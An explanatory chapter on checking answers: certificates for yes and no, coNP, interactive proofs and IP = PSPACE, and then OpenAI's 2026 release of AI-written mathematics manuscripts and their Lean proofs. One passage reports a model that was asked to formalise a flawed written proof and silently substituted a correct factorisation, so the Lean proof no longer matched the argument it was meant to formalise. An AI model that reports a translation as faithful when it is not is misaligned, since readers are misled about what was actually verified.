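The researchers could also calculate the best possible outcome for 218 stations in and around New York. They couldn't do this for the whole country, even with several days of computing. Auctions with SATFC lost only about 5% more broadcasting value than the best outcome. PicoSAT did almost as well on this smaller problem.

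### Certificates for yes and for no

When SATFC found that a group of stations fitted, it produced a list of their channels that anyone could check against the list of forbidden pairs. A certificate like this lets you use an answer from someone with more computing power without having to trust them.

Suppose someone says that the best set in the ten-item knapsack problem is worth 375, and names items 2, 5 and 8. Their weights add up to 97 + 52 + 116 = 265, which is exactly the limit, and their values add up to 141 + 74 + 160 = 375. This proves that a set worth 375 exists, but a better one may exist too, because the relaxed problem only rules out sets worth more than 380.

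To rule that out, you can charge each item 1.4 points per unit of weight, which is exactly what item 6 is worth. No set that meets the limit can pay more than 265 × 1.4 = 371 in charges. Items 1 to 5 are worth 9.8 more than their charges in total, and items 7 to 10 are each worth less than theirs. This gives the same ceiling as before, 371 + 9.8 = 380.8, and a set worth 376 could fall short of it by at most 4.8:

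- Each unit of unused weight loses 1.4, so the set must weigh at least 262.
- Leaving out item 2 loses 5.2, so the set must include it.
- Including item 10 loses 4.6. The remaining 0.2 is too little to leave out any of items 1 to 5, but those five and item 10 weigh 277. So the set can't include item 10.
- The other eight items can be in or out, which gives 256 combinations. Only one of them, together with item 2, weighs between 262 and 265, and it is the set worth 375.

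This argument is a certificate for no. It takes longer to check than the packing list, but less time than going through all 1,024 sets. For larger problems, the difference between checking a yes and checking a no can be enormous. For example, the length of the 85,900-city tour is far quicker to check than the proof that no tour is shorter.

Some problems have short certificates for both answers. An employer can prove that not every applicant can have a suitable job by pointing out, say, three applicants who between them are suited to only two jobs. A number's prime factors show whether or not it has a factor below 1,000. The class of problems with quickly checkable no-answers is called *coNP*. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lie outside it, but most complexity theorists think they do. If so, some true claims that no load is good enough have no certificate short enough to check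 quickly.

### Questioning a helper you don't trust

A checker who can ask questions can test some claims that have no known short certificate. Suppose a helper claims that two large railway maps without station names show different networks, not the same network drawn in two ways. If they were the same, the helper could prove it by matching up the stations. Nobody knows a short certificate that always works for showing that they are different, but the checker can do this:

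1. Secretly toss a coin to choose one of the maps.
2. Redraw it with the stations in random positions.
3. Ask the helper which map it came from.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough helper can always tell which one the redrawn map came from. If they are the same, the map could equally well have come from either one, so the helper can only guess. A lying helper has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The checker only needs to toss coins and redraw maps, but must keep the coin tosses secret.

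Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*. The checker is a fast randomised procedure. The helper, or *prover*, can have unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains NP and coNP, so an interactive proof can be used to check the claim that no load is worth more than a given amount.

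Shamir built on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan for checking how many assignments make a formula true. For example, the formula "A or B" is true for three of the four assignments. If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression a + b − ab equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The prover claims that the expression's four values add up to 3.

1. The checker asks for the total over both values of b, as an expression in a. The honest answer is a + 1. Putting in a = 0 and a = 1 gives 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
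2. The checker picks a random number for a, say 5, which makes a + 1 equal to 6. It then asks for the original expression with a = 5. The honest answer is 5 − 4b. Putting in b = 0 and b = 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6, which matches.
3. The checker picks a random number for b, say 7, which makes 5 − 4b equal to −23. It then puts a = 5 and b = 7 into a + b − ab itself, and again gets −23.

If the prover had claimed a total of 4, it would have needed a false expression in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at most at one point, so the false expression would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random a. The prover would then have to defend that value in step 2, and the checker's own calculation in step 3 would almost certainly expose it. For a formula with 100 statements, the checker goes through 100 rounds like these instead of adding up 2^100 values. Curves replace the straight lines, but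 they also meet at only a limited number of points. A total of 0 means that no assignment works, so the checker can use this method to verify a "no" answer.

The prover still has to calculate the totals, which may take exponential time. Interactive proofs make it easier to check an answer somebody has found, but they don't help if nobody can find one.

### Machine-checked proofs from AI

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows fixed rules.

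The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Within days, then, someone had found a problem in 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release, and the true error rate could be much higher. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

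Before releasing ten results in August, OpenAI formalised the proofs in Lean, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Townsend, who thinks the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first in October too. In the same article, Kevin Buzzard describes looking at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

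A Lean proof is a certificate. If the kernel accepts it and it contains no gaps or extra assumptions, you can rely on the formal statement without trusting the model or following the argument. You still have to check that the formal statement answers your question. Suppose someone formalises the knapsack claim as "every set that weighs less than 265 is worth at most 375". This is true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. But the limit also allows sets that weigh exactly 265, and the proof doesn't rule out that one of those is worth more than 375.

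A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x^3 − x^2 − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)^2, which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)^2(x + 1), in its Lean version, so Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

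They found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim that the theorem or the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader who needs only the theorem can still rely on the Lean version, but anyone reusing a step from the paper needs to check that step separately.

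Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. Like other results of this kind, this one concerns all possible texts, and a mathematician may still be able to check one short statement in a few minutes.

The *exponential time hypothesis* is roughly the claim that, for some fixed δ above zero, any method for solving satisfiability problems with three-statement clauses takes at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas with n basic statements. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof, a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(δn) for every δ above zero. A running time of 2^√n, for example, would meet that condition, and would mean only 1,024 steps for 100 statements. The claimed method is still slower than polynomial time, so it would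 not settle whether P equals NP.

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper does, though it is still enough to disprove the hypothesis. Readers who rely on the Lean version have to check that it defines a formula and a computing step in the usual way. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, are reviewing the work with Ryan Williams. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, all three have said that their involvement does not certify the work.

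Sometimes outsiders have nothing to check. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

Until someone has checked a proof, a reader can treat it like any other unsettled case and compare the consequences of wrongly believing it and wrongly doubting it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture among the October claims and adds that mathematicians haven't confirmed them. If the conjecture is true, the 87.8% guarantee for Max-Cut can't be improved unless P = NP. A researcher who wrongly believes the proof may give up on a better method that exists, while one who wrongly doubts it may spend years looking for one that doesn't exist. But a host who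 wants to divide quarrelling guests between two rooms doesn't need to wait, because the 87.8% guarantee holds whether or not the conjecture is true.
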